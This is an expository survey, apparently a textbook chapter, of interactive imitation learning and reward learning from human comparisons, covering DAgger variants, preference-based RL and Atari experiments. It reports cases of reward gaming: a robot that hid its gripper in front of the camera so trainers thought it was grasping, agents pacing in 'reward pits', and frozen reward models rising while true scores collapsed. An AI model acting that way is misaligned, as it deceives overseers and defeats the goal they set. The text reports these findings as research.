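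Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. The arm could only rotate at its base and extend. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a games controller. Starting from these, they trained one policy with 40 more demonstrations and another with two rounds of DAgger, each with 20 runs. To label a run, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved. The session took about two hours. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded in about 60 per cent of tests, and those trained with DAgger succeeded in about 40 per cent.

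The labels were part of the problem. Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to give new demonstrations and then to reproduce their own movements with the mouse. The correlation between the two was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension. The DAgger runs also took the arm into awkward positions that required backing up or sharp turns. On held-out data, DAgger policies missed the labelled extension by 3.4 millimetres on average, compared with 2.1 for the others. The linear bound allows for this higher ε, though inconsistent labels probably contributed to it too.

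Laskey and colleagues used a perfect simulated trainer to compare DAgger with demonstrations in 100 random grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares. DAgger did better when the policy was a linear classifier too simple to copy the trainer. Both methods learned at the same rate with deep decision trees, which could copy the trainer, even when a label had a 30 per cent chance of being random.

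They also proved that DAgger can settle on a bad policy no matter how much data it gets. In their example, a racing car reaches a fork between a paved road and a muddy one. If the first policy turns onto the muddy road, most of the labels will be for driving on mud, and the agent may learn to drive well on mud without learning to take the paved road. This is consistent with Ross and colleagues' guarantee, which compares the agent with the best policy for the states it collected.

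The robot study was a pilot with ten people and only two rounds of DAgger, whereas the kart needed at least five. It is good evidence that people label poorly from video, but weaker evidence of how a longer DAgger run would have performed.

### Letting the expert take over

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that executing some of the expert's actions, as the β option does, creates a new problem, even though it might seem to restore the missing feedback. Control switches between person and agent from one step to the next, so the steering seems to lag. People respond by overcorrecting, much as pilots can set an aircraft oscillating while trying to steady it.

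In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the expert takes over when the agent driving the car gets into danger, and keeps full control until the car is safe again. The software adds only the actions from these takeovers to the data and retrains the policy. The expert therefore feels the effect of every action that becomes a label, and the labels still cover situations caused by the agent's mistakes.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. Each method began with a policy cloned from 10,000 steps of expert driving and collected about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with DAgger or further cloning. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as β shrank and the person had less control.

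On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little data for statistical significance, and one road departure and one collision are weak evidence for ranking HG-DAgger above DAgger.

The takeovers also showed where the policy was unreliable. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and Kelly and colleagues used the disagreement among them to measure its uncertainty. They set a danger threshold at the average uncertainty when the expert took over, calculated from the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy collided about twelve times as often when it started above this threshold as below it. Later robots use similar measures to decide when to ask for help.

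In some newer systems, the person adds a correction to the robot's own movement while feeling the forces involved, so control doesn't have to pass back and forth. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) objects that this burdens the person with matching what the robot is doing.

### When the expert does not intervene

HG-DAgger ignores everything the agent does between takeovers. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, use those stretches as evidence too. If an expert who is ready to take the wheel leaves the car alone, its driving is presumably good enough. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), repeats this cycle of supervised driving and takeovers.

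1. The agent drives, and the expert takes over whenever its driving is no longer good enough.
2. The software marks the agent's uninterrupted actions as acceptable and the situation that prompted a takeover as bad. It treats the expert's actions during the takeover as nearly optimal.
3. It turns these judgments into constraints on the agent's action values. For example, an acceptable action must have a value on the good side of a threshold.
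4. The agent learns action values that fit the constraints from all rounds so far, and drives again.

The car learns how to return from the edge of the track by cloning the expert's actions during a takeover. With EIL, it can also learn that the middle of the track is better, because the expert doesn't intervene there.

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL with a human expert on a real and a simulated driving task. It learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute. That minute excludes the time the expert spent watching. They acknowledge that takeovers reduce the need for alertness but that the expert must still stay alert. EIL depends on this because an expert who misses a near-collision in effect approves it.

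EIL needs fewer labels because the agent only has to satisfy the expert. Spencer and colleagues point out that learning the best action everywhere would require asking the expert everywhere. However, an agent that stops learning once the expert is satisfied may never become more than adequate, as probably happened with TAMER's Tetris players. For many robots, this is a sensible trade-off. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) reports using takeovers and demonstrations to train a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot within 15 minutes, with no reward function or earlier training.

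### "More" and "less"

A directional correction, such as "more throttle" or "less throttle", requires less from the trainer than a takeover, but the software has to set the size of the change. Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, base the size on the agent's uncertainty instead of fixing it in advance, and use the corrected action to guide exploration.

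Their algorithm, PPMP (Predictive Probabilistic Merging of Policies), gives the policy network ten separate output layers. If the ten proposed actions differ widely, the agent is uncertain. When the trainer gives a direction h, either +1 or −1, the agent executes

a = a₀ + (0.25 + 0.5·G)·h

where a₀ is the action it would otherwise have taken and the numbers are fractions of the control's full range. G lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the agent's uncertainty. Suppose a spacecraft's agent proposes a thrust of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the trainer presses "more". A very uncertain agent tries about 0.85 and a confident one about 0.35. The minimum step of 0.25 ensures that the trainer always sees an effect.

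After the step, the agent receives the task's own reward and learns from it with DDPG, which GUIDE also used. Corrections lead the agent to try different actions, and it learns from the reward whether to repeat them. A second network learns to predict corrected actions, so the trainer doesn't have to repeat a correction in every similar state. The agent uses the predicted action only if its estimated value is higher than that of the policy's own action.

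Scholten and colleagues compared PPMP with DDPG alone and with D-COACH, which learns only from directional corrections and is unrelated to the COACH that trained the TurtleBot. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, driving a car out of a valley and landing a spacecraft. With a simulated trainer, PPMP learned faster and ended with better policies on all three. Without corrections, DDPG found a good policy within 200 episodes only for the pendulum. When more than 10 per cent of the corrections were wrong, D-COACH failed, while PPMP was hardly affected. Three people then acted as trainers, for four recorded runs per algorithm, and the results agreed with those from the simulated trainer. But in the valley task performance sometimes got worse again after improving, probably because people stopped helping after an early success.

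One test used a simulated trainer that could fly the spacecraft but not land it. PPMP learned to fly from the trainer's corrections and to land from the reward. A method that only copies the trainer could not have learned to land. Unlike DAgger, HG-DAgger and EIL, however, PPMP needs a reward function.

### When copying is already enough

The case for DAgger rests on the difference between T² and T. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this difference disappears under common conditions. The paper analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which developers already use to train most cloned policies and language models. This loss penalises a policy by log(1/p) when it gave the expert's action probability p.

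Their proof considers the whole run instead of one step at a time. Let ρ be the probability that the agent would disagree with the expert at least once during a run. A run without a disagreement costs nothing extra, and any other run costs at most T extra, so the expected extra cost is at most Tρ. Before the first disagreement, agent and expert are in the same states. It therefore makes no difference to ρ which of them is in control, and demonstrations alone are enough to estimate it. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, minimising the logarithmic loss on n demonstrations brings ρ down to roughly

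log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent. T does not appear in this expression, provided that the policy applies one rule at every step.

If the demonstrations have brought ρ down to 10 per cent, the extra cost is at most 20 on a 200-step drive and 40 on a 400-step drive, so doubling the length only doubles this bound. The older bound of T²ε still holds for a given ε, but ε can fall by about half when a demonstration is twice as long, because it has twice as many labelled steps from which to learn the same rule.

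DAgger's corresponding bound is u times as large, so it is no better unless mistakes do very little harm. Foster and colleagues also construct a simple problem in which the shortfall of any method, interactive or not, is at least proportional to T/n. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. It did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complex rule.

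The most demanding condition is that the model can represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues ensured this by using a network as the expert and giving the agent the same type of network, which nobody can do for a human driver. Kelly and colleagues note that their driver could see much that the car's policy did not receive. The policy's only inputs were seven numbers about the car's position, speed and surroundings, so if the driver used anything else, no available policy could match them exactly. The kart's linear controller and the linear classifier in Laskey and colleagues' grid worlds were similarly limited, but DAgger still beat cloning in both cases.

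### Where interaction still helps

Foster and colleagues give examples in which interaction does better, though they call them somewhat contrived. In one, the expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern that takes many demonstrations to copy. An interactive agent can ignore the pattern, make any first move and learn how the expert would continue from there.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea. An expert might pass obstacles on the left or the right for no particular reason. Cloning and DAgger both try to reproduce these choices, but the action values would show that either side works. The paper's algorithm, OVI, queries the expert for actions in the states the agent visits. It then searches for the value function that most favours the expert's actions over the agent's, shifts the agent towards high-valued actions and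 repeats. Viano and colleagues prove that this works efficiently whenever the model can represent the expert's action values, even if it cannot represent the expert's policy. No method can guarantee this from demonstrations alone, because in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of states.

They tested the idea on four simulated control tasks, with an expert network 64 units wide and agents between 2 and 64 units wide. Cloning and DAgger both performed well when the agent had 64 units but got worse as its network shrank, while OVI did well even at the smallest size. DAgger and OVI had the same number of rounds of expert labels, so the difference came from how each method used them.

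Foster and colleagues' argument requires the agent to match the expert's actions, but a copied steering angle or joint torque is nearly always slightly off. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) calls settings like theirs ill-suited to continuous control for this reason. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems that look harmless. An error that grows by 10 per cent per step is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. If the system is unstable, no method without interaction can avoid this growth. In stable systems, less demanding remedies include collecting more varied demonstrations and having the policy commit to several actions at a time.

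Foster and colleagues also count the expert's effort in whole runs. Li and Zhang count labelled states instead in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024), which is closer to the effort a person actually makes. Their variant of DAgger runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert to label it and updates immediately. Let C be the effort of labelling one state this way, relative to one step of an ordinary demonstration. Under the same conditions on the expert and the model, interaction has a better guarantee than cloning if C is well below T/u. For the 200-step drive with u = 5, this holds if labelling a state takes much less effort than demonstrating 40 steps.

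The experiments used four simulated movement tasks, with trained networks as experts. On several of these tasks, the interactive method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though its advantage was smaller on the easier tasks. At C = 2, combining a suitable number of demonstrations with interactive labels gave the best results.

Li and Zhang use the example of a car on a cliff road to explain why it helps to combine demonstrations with interaction. An agent that starts with interaction alone keeps driving over the edge and sees little of the road. An agent with only demonstrations learns the road but may get stuck in a lay-by that the expert never enters. An agent with demonstrations of the road and a few labels in the lay-by can handle both. Kelly and colleagues' procedure also starts with demonstrations, using 10,000 steps of ordinary driving before the first takeover.

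The analysis ignores the time and effort of running the agent. At one label per run, 400 labels take 400 runs, which is trivial in simulation but takes more than three hours on a robot arm that needs thirty seconds per attempt. A takeover labels many neighbouring states in one run. Li and Zhang note that this may take less effort than separate questions about each state, but they leave a detailed model of that effort to future work.

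## Comparisons requested during training

DAgger and HG-DAgger need a trainer who can perform the task. Hardly anyone could steer Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, through a backflip, but most people can see which of two attempts looks more like one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents from such judgments. With COACH, the agent learns only while a trainer is giving feedback, which is impractical for Atari games that take thousands of hours of play to learn well. Christiano's team instead asked for occasional comparisons, fitted a reward model to the answers, and used the model to train the agent without a person watching.

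### Three processes at once

Their system runs the interactive loop as three parallel processes. The agent trains against the current reward model. A trainer compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and, for each pair, picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The reward model updates on all the answers so far except the "can't tell" ones.

The agent keeps training without waiting for people to answer comparison requests. The reward changes whenever the reward model is updated, so Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn from fresh experience and then discard it.

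Longer clips taught the model more per comparison but less per frame, so the clip length was a compromise. People needed a moment to understand even the shortest clip, and after that their answering time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team looked for the shortest clips that did not waste trainers' time on working out what was happening.

The experiments also used more comparisons early in training. An Atari run began with 500 comparisons of random play, and the rate of new comparisons then fell to about half after 5 million steps and a tenth after 45 million. This gave the agent a usable reward from the start and left some labels for behaviour that appeared later.

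### From summed reward to a preference

To predict the trainer's choice between clips A and B, the software adds up the rewards that the model r̂(s, a) predicts for the steps in each clip, giving R̂(A) and R̂(B), and computes

P(A preferred) = exp(R̂(A)) / (exp(R̂(A)) + exp(R̂(B)))

This is the choice formula introduced earlier, with two clips as the options and β = 1. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model and have used it for paired comparisons since 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

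loss = −Σ [μ(A)·log P(A preferred) + μ(B)·log P(B preferred)]

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. The chosen clip has μ = 1 and the other has μ = 0, while a tie gives both clips 0.5.

In one pair of clips of the robot arm with the plug, the model's predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for clip A and 0.5 for clip B, so it predicts an 82 per cent chance that the trainer will pick A. If the trainer picks A, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20, and training changes the predicted rewards only slightly. If the trainer picks B, the loss is 1.70, and training lowers the predicted rewards in A and raises those in B. Once the sums have moved to 1.4 for A and 1.1 for B, the loss has halved to 0.85.

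People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the difference is obvious. The software therefore treats one answer in ten as random, which lowers the 82 per cent to 79. Even when the model strongly favours A, the predicted chance that the person chooses B is at least 5 per cent, so a single mistaken answer cannot produce a loss above 3.0.

### What 700 and 5,500 labels achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the games' scores from the agent and used the true reward only to measure its progress. Most trainers were contractors who received a short description of the task and, for Atari, first played the game for five minutes. They took three to five seconds per answer, and each run took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

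With 700 human labels, the agents performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robotics tasks, although their training was less stable. In Atari, with 5,500 human labels, they improved substantially on most games but had more trouble matching ordinary reinforcement learning. The clips in those 5,500 comparisons covered about half a per cent of the agent's 50 million steps.

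The team measured the effect of human imperfection by comparing human labels with those of a simulated trainer, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. In Atari, human labels often did only as well as a set of simulated labels 40 per cent smaller. Contractors made mistakes and disagreed with one another. They also worked at uneven rates, so some parts of the game received too many labels and others too few.

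There were exceptions in both directions. Human labels clearly beat simulated ones for Ant, a four-legged robot, because the contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores. People rewarded getting closer to the cars ahead, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed one trained on the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Each of these results from human labels comes from a single run, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

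The instructions for the robotics tasks were nearly reward functions themselves. For Hopper, contractors were told to favour movement to the right and use height as a tiebreaker. These tests show that comparisons can convey a goal that somebody has already defined. The backflip is closer to the method's real purpose. After 900 queries, which took less than an hour, Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, the agent practised for about 70 simulated hours in that time. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip. The researchers gave the backflip labels themselves and judged the result from video.

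The blog post also describes a robot that learned to deceive its trainers. Instead of grasping an object as intended, it placed its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. More feedback alone could not have fixed the problem, because the trainers kept approving what they saw.

### Labels collected only at the start

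To find out whether the trainer has to stay involved, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training. The Atari agents did poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. A shortage of labels cannot explain this, because the researchers used 5,000 simulated labels, nearly as many as in a normal run. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and they repeated the same sequence of shots in endless rallies.

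As the agent improves, it visits different states. At the start it moves its paddle at random and misses most balls. Many comparisons are then between a clip in which it loses a point and one in which it doesn't, so the reward model learns that losing a point is bad. The agent rarely wins a point at this stage, so the model gets little evidence that winning one is good. The resulting reward ranks these early clips well enough, but an agent trained on it stops missing and begins to play long rallies, which none of the labelled clips show. As long as the agent keeps returning the ball, the predicted reward hardly depends on where it aims, so it has no incentive to attack. When comparisons are requested throughout training, as they normally are, the trainer soon sees a winning shot next to a long rally and prefers the winning shot.

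The Pong agent reaches unfamiliar states as it improves, unlike the cloned driver in the previous section, which reached them by making mistakes. A reward model that was more accurate on random play would not have solved the problem, because random play contains too few winning shots to learn from.

This was a harsh test of passive reward modelling because all the labelled behaviour came from an untrained agent, whereas recordings of competent players would have included winning shots. The test also used simulated labels and only three runs per game, though later Atari experiments with frozen reward models showed a similar weakness.

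### Choosing which clips to show

A trainer can judge only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so the software looks for informative ones. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labels, and rewarded the agent with the average of their outputs. To choose pairs for the trainer, the software drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most.

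Suppose three models estimate the chance that clip A will be preferred in each of two pairs. Their estimates are 90, 50 and 10 per cent for the first pair, and all 50 per cent for the second. Disagreement sampling picks the first pair, because at most one of those estimates can be right and the answer will help to show which. The answer for the second pair would add little information, since all three models already rate the clips as about equally good. Entropy sampling, another common rule, depends only on how close the average estimate is to 50 per cent. The average is 50 per cent for both pairs, so this rule rates them equally.

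Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a rule called information gain, which is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual models. It is about 0.35 bits for the first pair and 0 for the second, out of a maximum of 1 bit per comparison. Their method tracks a probability distribution over a small set of parameters instead of training several networks. It needed no more labels than other Bayesian methods and ran much faster.

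In the 2017 experiments, choosing pairs by disagreement gave worse results on some tasks than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and said that the software should ideally choose the comparison whose answer would be most useful. Disagreement doesn't measure this, because the models may disagree most about two clumsy movements that the agent is about to abandon anyway. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) nevertheless uses the rule because it most reliably led to the best policies in an earlier comparison of selection rules.

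### Twenty-five dollars of compute, thirty-six of labour

Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing, for a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further already had diminishing returns. Halving the labels would have saved $18 of the $61 total.

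The estimate includes only the time spent answering, paid at minimum wage, for a task that anyone can judge after five minutes of play. An expert at $100 an hour would cost $500 for the same five hours, and labels would then be by far the larger expense.

### PEBBLE: scoring old experience again

The 2017 system discarded experience after using it, because rewards from an old version of the model could mislead the agent. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) keeps all experience in a replay buffer and recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. One answer from the trainer can therefore change the rewards of thousands of past steps. If the arm once earned 0.6 for pressing the plug against the plate and the updated model predicts −0.4, the agent learns from the old recording with the new reward.

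PEBBLE also improves the first comparisons the trainer is asked to make. An untrained agent twitches at random, so a trainer can hardly say which of two movements is better. PEBBLE's agent therefore explores for its first 10,000 steps without feedback from the trainer, rewarded for reaching states far from those it has already visited. This gives the trainer more varied behaviour to compare.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with simulated labels on three walking and running tasks. With 1,400 labels, it matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. Recalculating the rewards improved PEBBLE's performance a lot, and the initial exploration improved it further. Choosing questions by disagreement or entropy helped on the hardest of the three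 tasks but not on the other two.

They also acted as trainers themselves, for at most an hour per behaviour. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 queries, compared with 900 in 2017. At three to five seconds per answer, the 50 queries would take about four minutes at most. Another simulated robot, Walker, had earned the maximum score on a hand-written reward while using only one leg. With 200 human queries, it learned to walk on both. These are single demonstrations by people who knew the algorithm, so the eighteenfold reduction in queries for the backflip is only a rough indication.

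### Fewer labels, and easier ones

Much of the later work uses Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens doors, presses handles and so on. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs of clips that should be easy to judge because the arm moves a good deal in both, and in different directions. It also gives the agent a bonus for visiting states that resemble the preferred clips but that it has rarely reached. With 250 labels, its best version locked a door almost every time, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more labels to do so. Across six tasks it averaged 97 per cent success, compared with 53 per cent for PEBBLE.

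Only part of this gain comes from better questions, because the exploration bonus alone also improved the results. The trainer was simulated and could compare every pair equally easily, so the experiments could not measure the main benefit Ni and colleagues intended, sparing people confusing questions. That benefit could be considerable, since performance dropped sharply when they made 10 per cent of the labels wrong. *DAPPER* (2025) also tries to avoid confusing questions, by learning from past "can't tell" answers which pairs people can distinguish.

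*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what the agent does between questions. The agent learns to predict the effects of its actions, simulates several possible futures and picks one with a high predicted reward or one it knows little about. Similarly, when asking questions, it favours clips whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain, so the trainer spends more time judging behaviour the agent might adopt. On ten Meta-World tasks with equal numbers of simulated labels, its success rate averaged 76 per cent over the whole of training, compared with 61 to 63 per cent for the alternatives. Without the new way of choosing questions, it averaged 69 per cent. When Nabail and colleagues chose questions by entropy instead, the agent almost never opened a door.

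The choice of questions matters much more in some studies than in others. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated system needed 958 random questions to reduce its errors in predicting preferences to 10 per cent, compared with 563 and 413 under two methods of choosing questions. In *LEMUR* (2026), asking about uncertain pairs helped only modestly, and the amount of behaviour each question covered had a much larger effect. That agrees with the 2017 finding that longer clips are more informative per comparison, though they take people longer to watch.

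Software can also provide some of the labels, so that people need to provide fewer. *Preference VLM* (2025) adds a model that relates images to text, and performs at least as well as PEBBLE while using half as many human labels.

Most of these label counts come from simulated trainers, and a person's preferences may differ from the true reward. The five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) could see each clip's true return on the screen, but in one comparison most of them preferred the clip with the lower return because the movement in the other clip looked clumsy. A simulated trainer would always have chosen the clip with the higher return.

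### Comparing answers from language models

For a language model, the comparison is between two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared passive and interactive training of a 9-billion-parameter model. The passive version compared only the original model's answers. In the interactive version, they updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. Earlier systems of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented this.

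The interactive version did much better than the passive one with the same number of labels. It improved further when the software wrote sixteen answers to each prompt and asked about the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched passive training on 200,000. If a person needs a minute to read and compare two answers, that is about 330 hours of work instead of 3,300. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction in labels at a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond their passive data. Their labels came from a larger reward model trained on real human choices.

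*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing which pairs to compare instead of picking them at random. The study used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model from comparisons without a separate reward model, and automated judges labelled the pairs. Choosing the pairs made each cycle about 20 times as long. The main benefit was for a small model whose general abilities sometimes collapsed with random pairs but held up with chosen ones.

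The two studies chose their pairs very differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Oh and colleagues first picked the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, but then kept the pairs whose two answers it rated furthest apart. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the outcomes of those comparisons are the easiest to predict, so labelling them adds little information. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) also found in simulations that the choice of selection rule can matter more than whether to use one. Three established rules sometimes did worse than random choice, while a rule designed to make the model's estimates more precise often did substantially better.

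## Demonstrations and comparisons together in Atari

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer must climb down ladders and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key, which earns the first points. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far, so a trainer comparing clips of its play sees one failed attempt after another. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, identified this as one of two problems with learning from comparisons alone. The other is that comparisons convey information slowly. They assume a person gives 750 answers an hour, and each answer carries at most about one bit, so the person supplies only a few hundred bits an hour, while an hour of recorded play contains 54,000 choices of action.

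A team from DeepMind and OpenAI combined demonstrations with comparisons. The agent first learned from recordings of an expert games tester, and a trainer then compared clips of the agent's play, as in the 2017 system.

### Imitation first, then comparisons

The agent learns with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD). A neural network estimates the value Q(s, a) of every action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value. On the recorded steps, training also reduces an imitation loss:

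max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

Here a* is the tester's action, and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 1 for any other. If the network assigns a value of 2.0 to the tester's action and 1.6 to the best alternative, the loss is (1.6 + 1) − 2.0 = 0.6. The loss is zero once the value of the tester's action exceeds that of every alternative by at least 1.

The full protocol runs as follows.

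1. The agent trains on the demonstrations alone.
2. It plays the game, and the software picks 500 random pairs of 1.7-second clips for the trainer to compare.
3. In some experiments, the software adds 1,000 automatic labels. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips from step 2 with a random clip from the demonstrations and marks the demonstration as better.
4. The reward model trains on all these pairs.
5. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, this time with a predicted reward for every recorded step.
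6. The agent plays for 100,000 steps and learns from the predicted rewards. The trainer compares some new pairs, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far. This step repeats 500 times.

Step 1 gives the trainer something worth judging. Step 5 is necessary because DQfD also learns what return follows each of the tester's actions, and it needs rewards to do that. The demonstrations stay in the replay buffer, and the imitation loss applies to them throughout. The software recalculates the reward of a stored timestep whenever the agent learns from it, as PEBBLE did three years later.

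Automatic labels take no human time, but they rely on the tester playing better than the agent. This becomes less likely as the agent improves, and the software makes these labels only at the start. The trainer also labels fewer pairs over time, from roughly 50 per 100,000 steps early in training to about five at the end.

### Nine games and up to 6,800 labels

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine games for 50 million steps each. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, and reduced schedules used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Most experiments had three runs and used a simulated trainer that chose the clip with the higher game score. The agent never saw the score, which the software blacked out on the screen. The table gives average scores with the full schedule. The combined method includes automatic labels, and the last column shows DQfD with the game's own reward.

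| Game | Tester | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
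| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent learned nothing from comparisons alone. Points are so rare in these games that most pairs consist of two clips with no points, which the simulated trainer labels a tie. Demonstrations take the agent to parts of the game where the clips differ. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outscored one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In the games that needed demonstrations, a fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

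Adding comparisons improved imitation a lot. The combined method beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough to do so in seven of the nine games. However, the table shows it beating the tester only in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, and the tester was weak at Pong, losing by an average of eight points.

The gap between the last two columns is modest in several games, considering that the comparisons covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's steps. In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface with the divers it rescues, but the agent never learned to surface. A simulated trainer gives the same answer when comparing 11 points with 10 as when comparing 100 with 10, so the reward model failed to learn how much more rescuing divers was worth than shooting enemies.

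### About half the human time

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. At their assumed rate, labelling 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours and labelling 3,400 takes four and a half. Recording the demonstrations adds 12 to 84 minutes, depending on the game. To compare games, they rescaled the scores so that random play counted as 0 and the best result in each game as 1. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, the lowest score across the nine games was above the median score for 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations.

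The estimate leaves out the tester's practice time and treats an hour of expert play as equal to an hour of comparing clips. It is also based on simulated labels, which were generally better than human ones.

### When the tester plays badly

Demonstrations hurt the agent's performance in Enduro because the agent could easily drive better than the tester, but the imitation loss kept pushing it towards the tester's actions. Phasing out this loss during training improved the Enduro scores but lowered those in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still depended on the demonstrations.

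Automatic labels caused a similar problem in Breakout. Good players knock a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces behind it and clears many bricks. The tester did not do this, and the automatic labels lowered the agent's score. In Private Eye, however, these labels were essential. Imitation alone did well, but adding comparisons without automatic labels made the result much worse.

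### Trainers who tried to encourage exploration

Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to compare clips, and ran each condition once. Human labels gave better results than simulated ones only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of the pairs. Simulated errors at that rate had little effect in most games, but considerably reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

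The larger problem was that the contractors tried to coach the agent, despite instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent then sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

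The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They wanted the agent to keep going that way, but the reward model learned to reward the movement itself. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. For example, if the model gives reward for each step towards a ladder and doesn't penalise steps away from it, the agent can get more reward by pacing back and forth than by going on to the ladder.

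This is the positive circuits problem that Knox and Stone found with key presses, so switching from scores to comparisons does not remove it. Similar coaching helped in the 2017 Enduro experiment, probably because catching up with the cars ahead leads directly to overtaking them. A demonstration is a safer way to guide exploration, since it shows the whole route to the points.

### A reward model frozen after a successful run

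A finished reward model would save a lot of human time if new agents could reuse it. To test this, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained with live labels in any game, even though their reward reflected a full run's labels from the first step, which should have made the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed.

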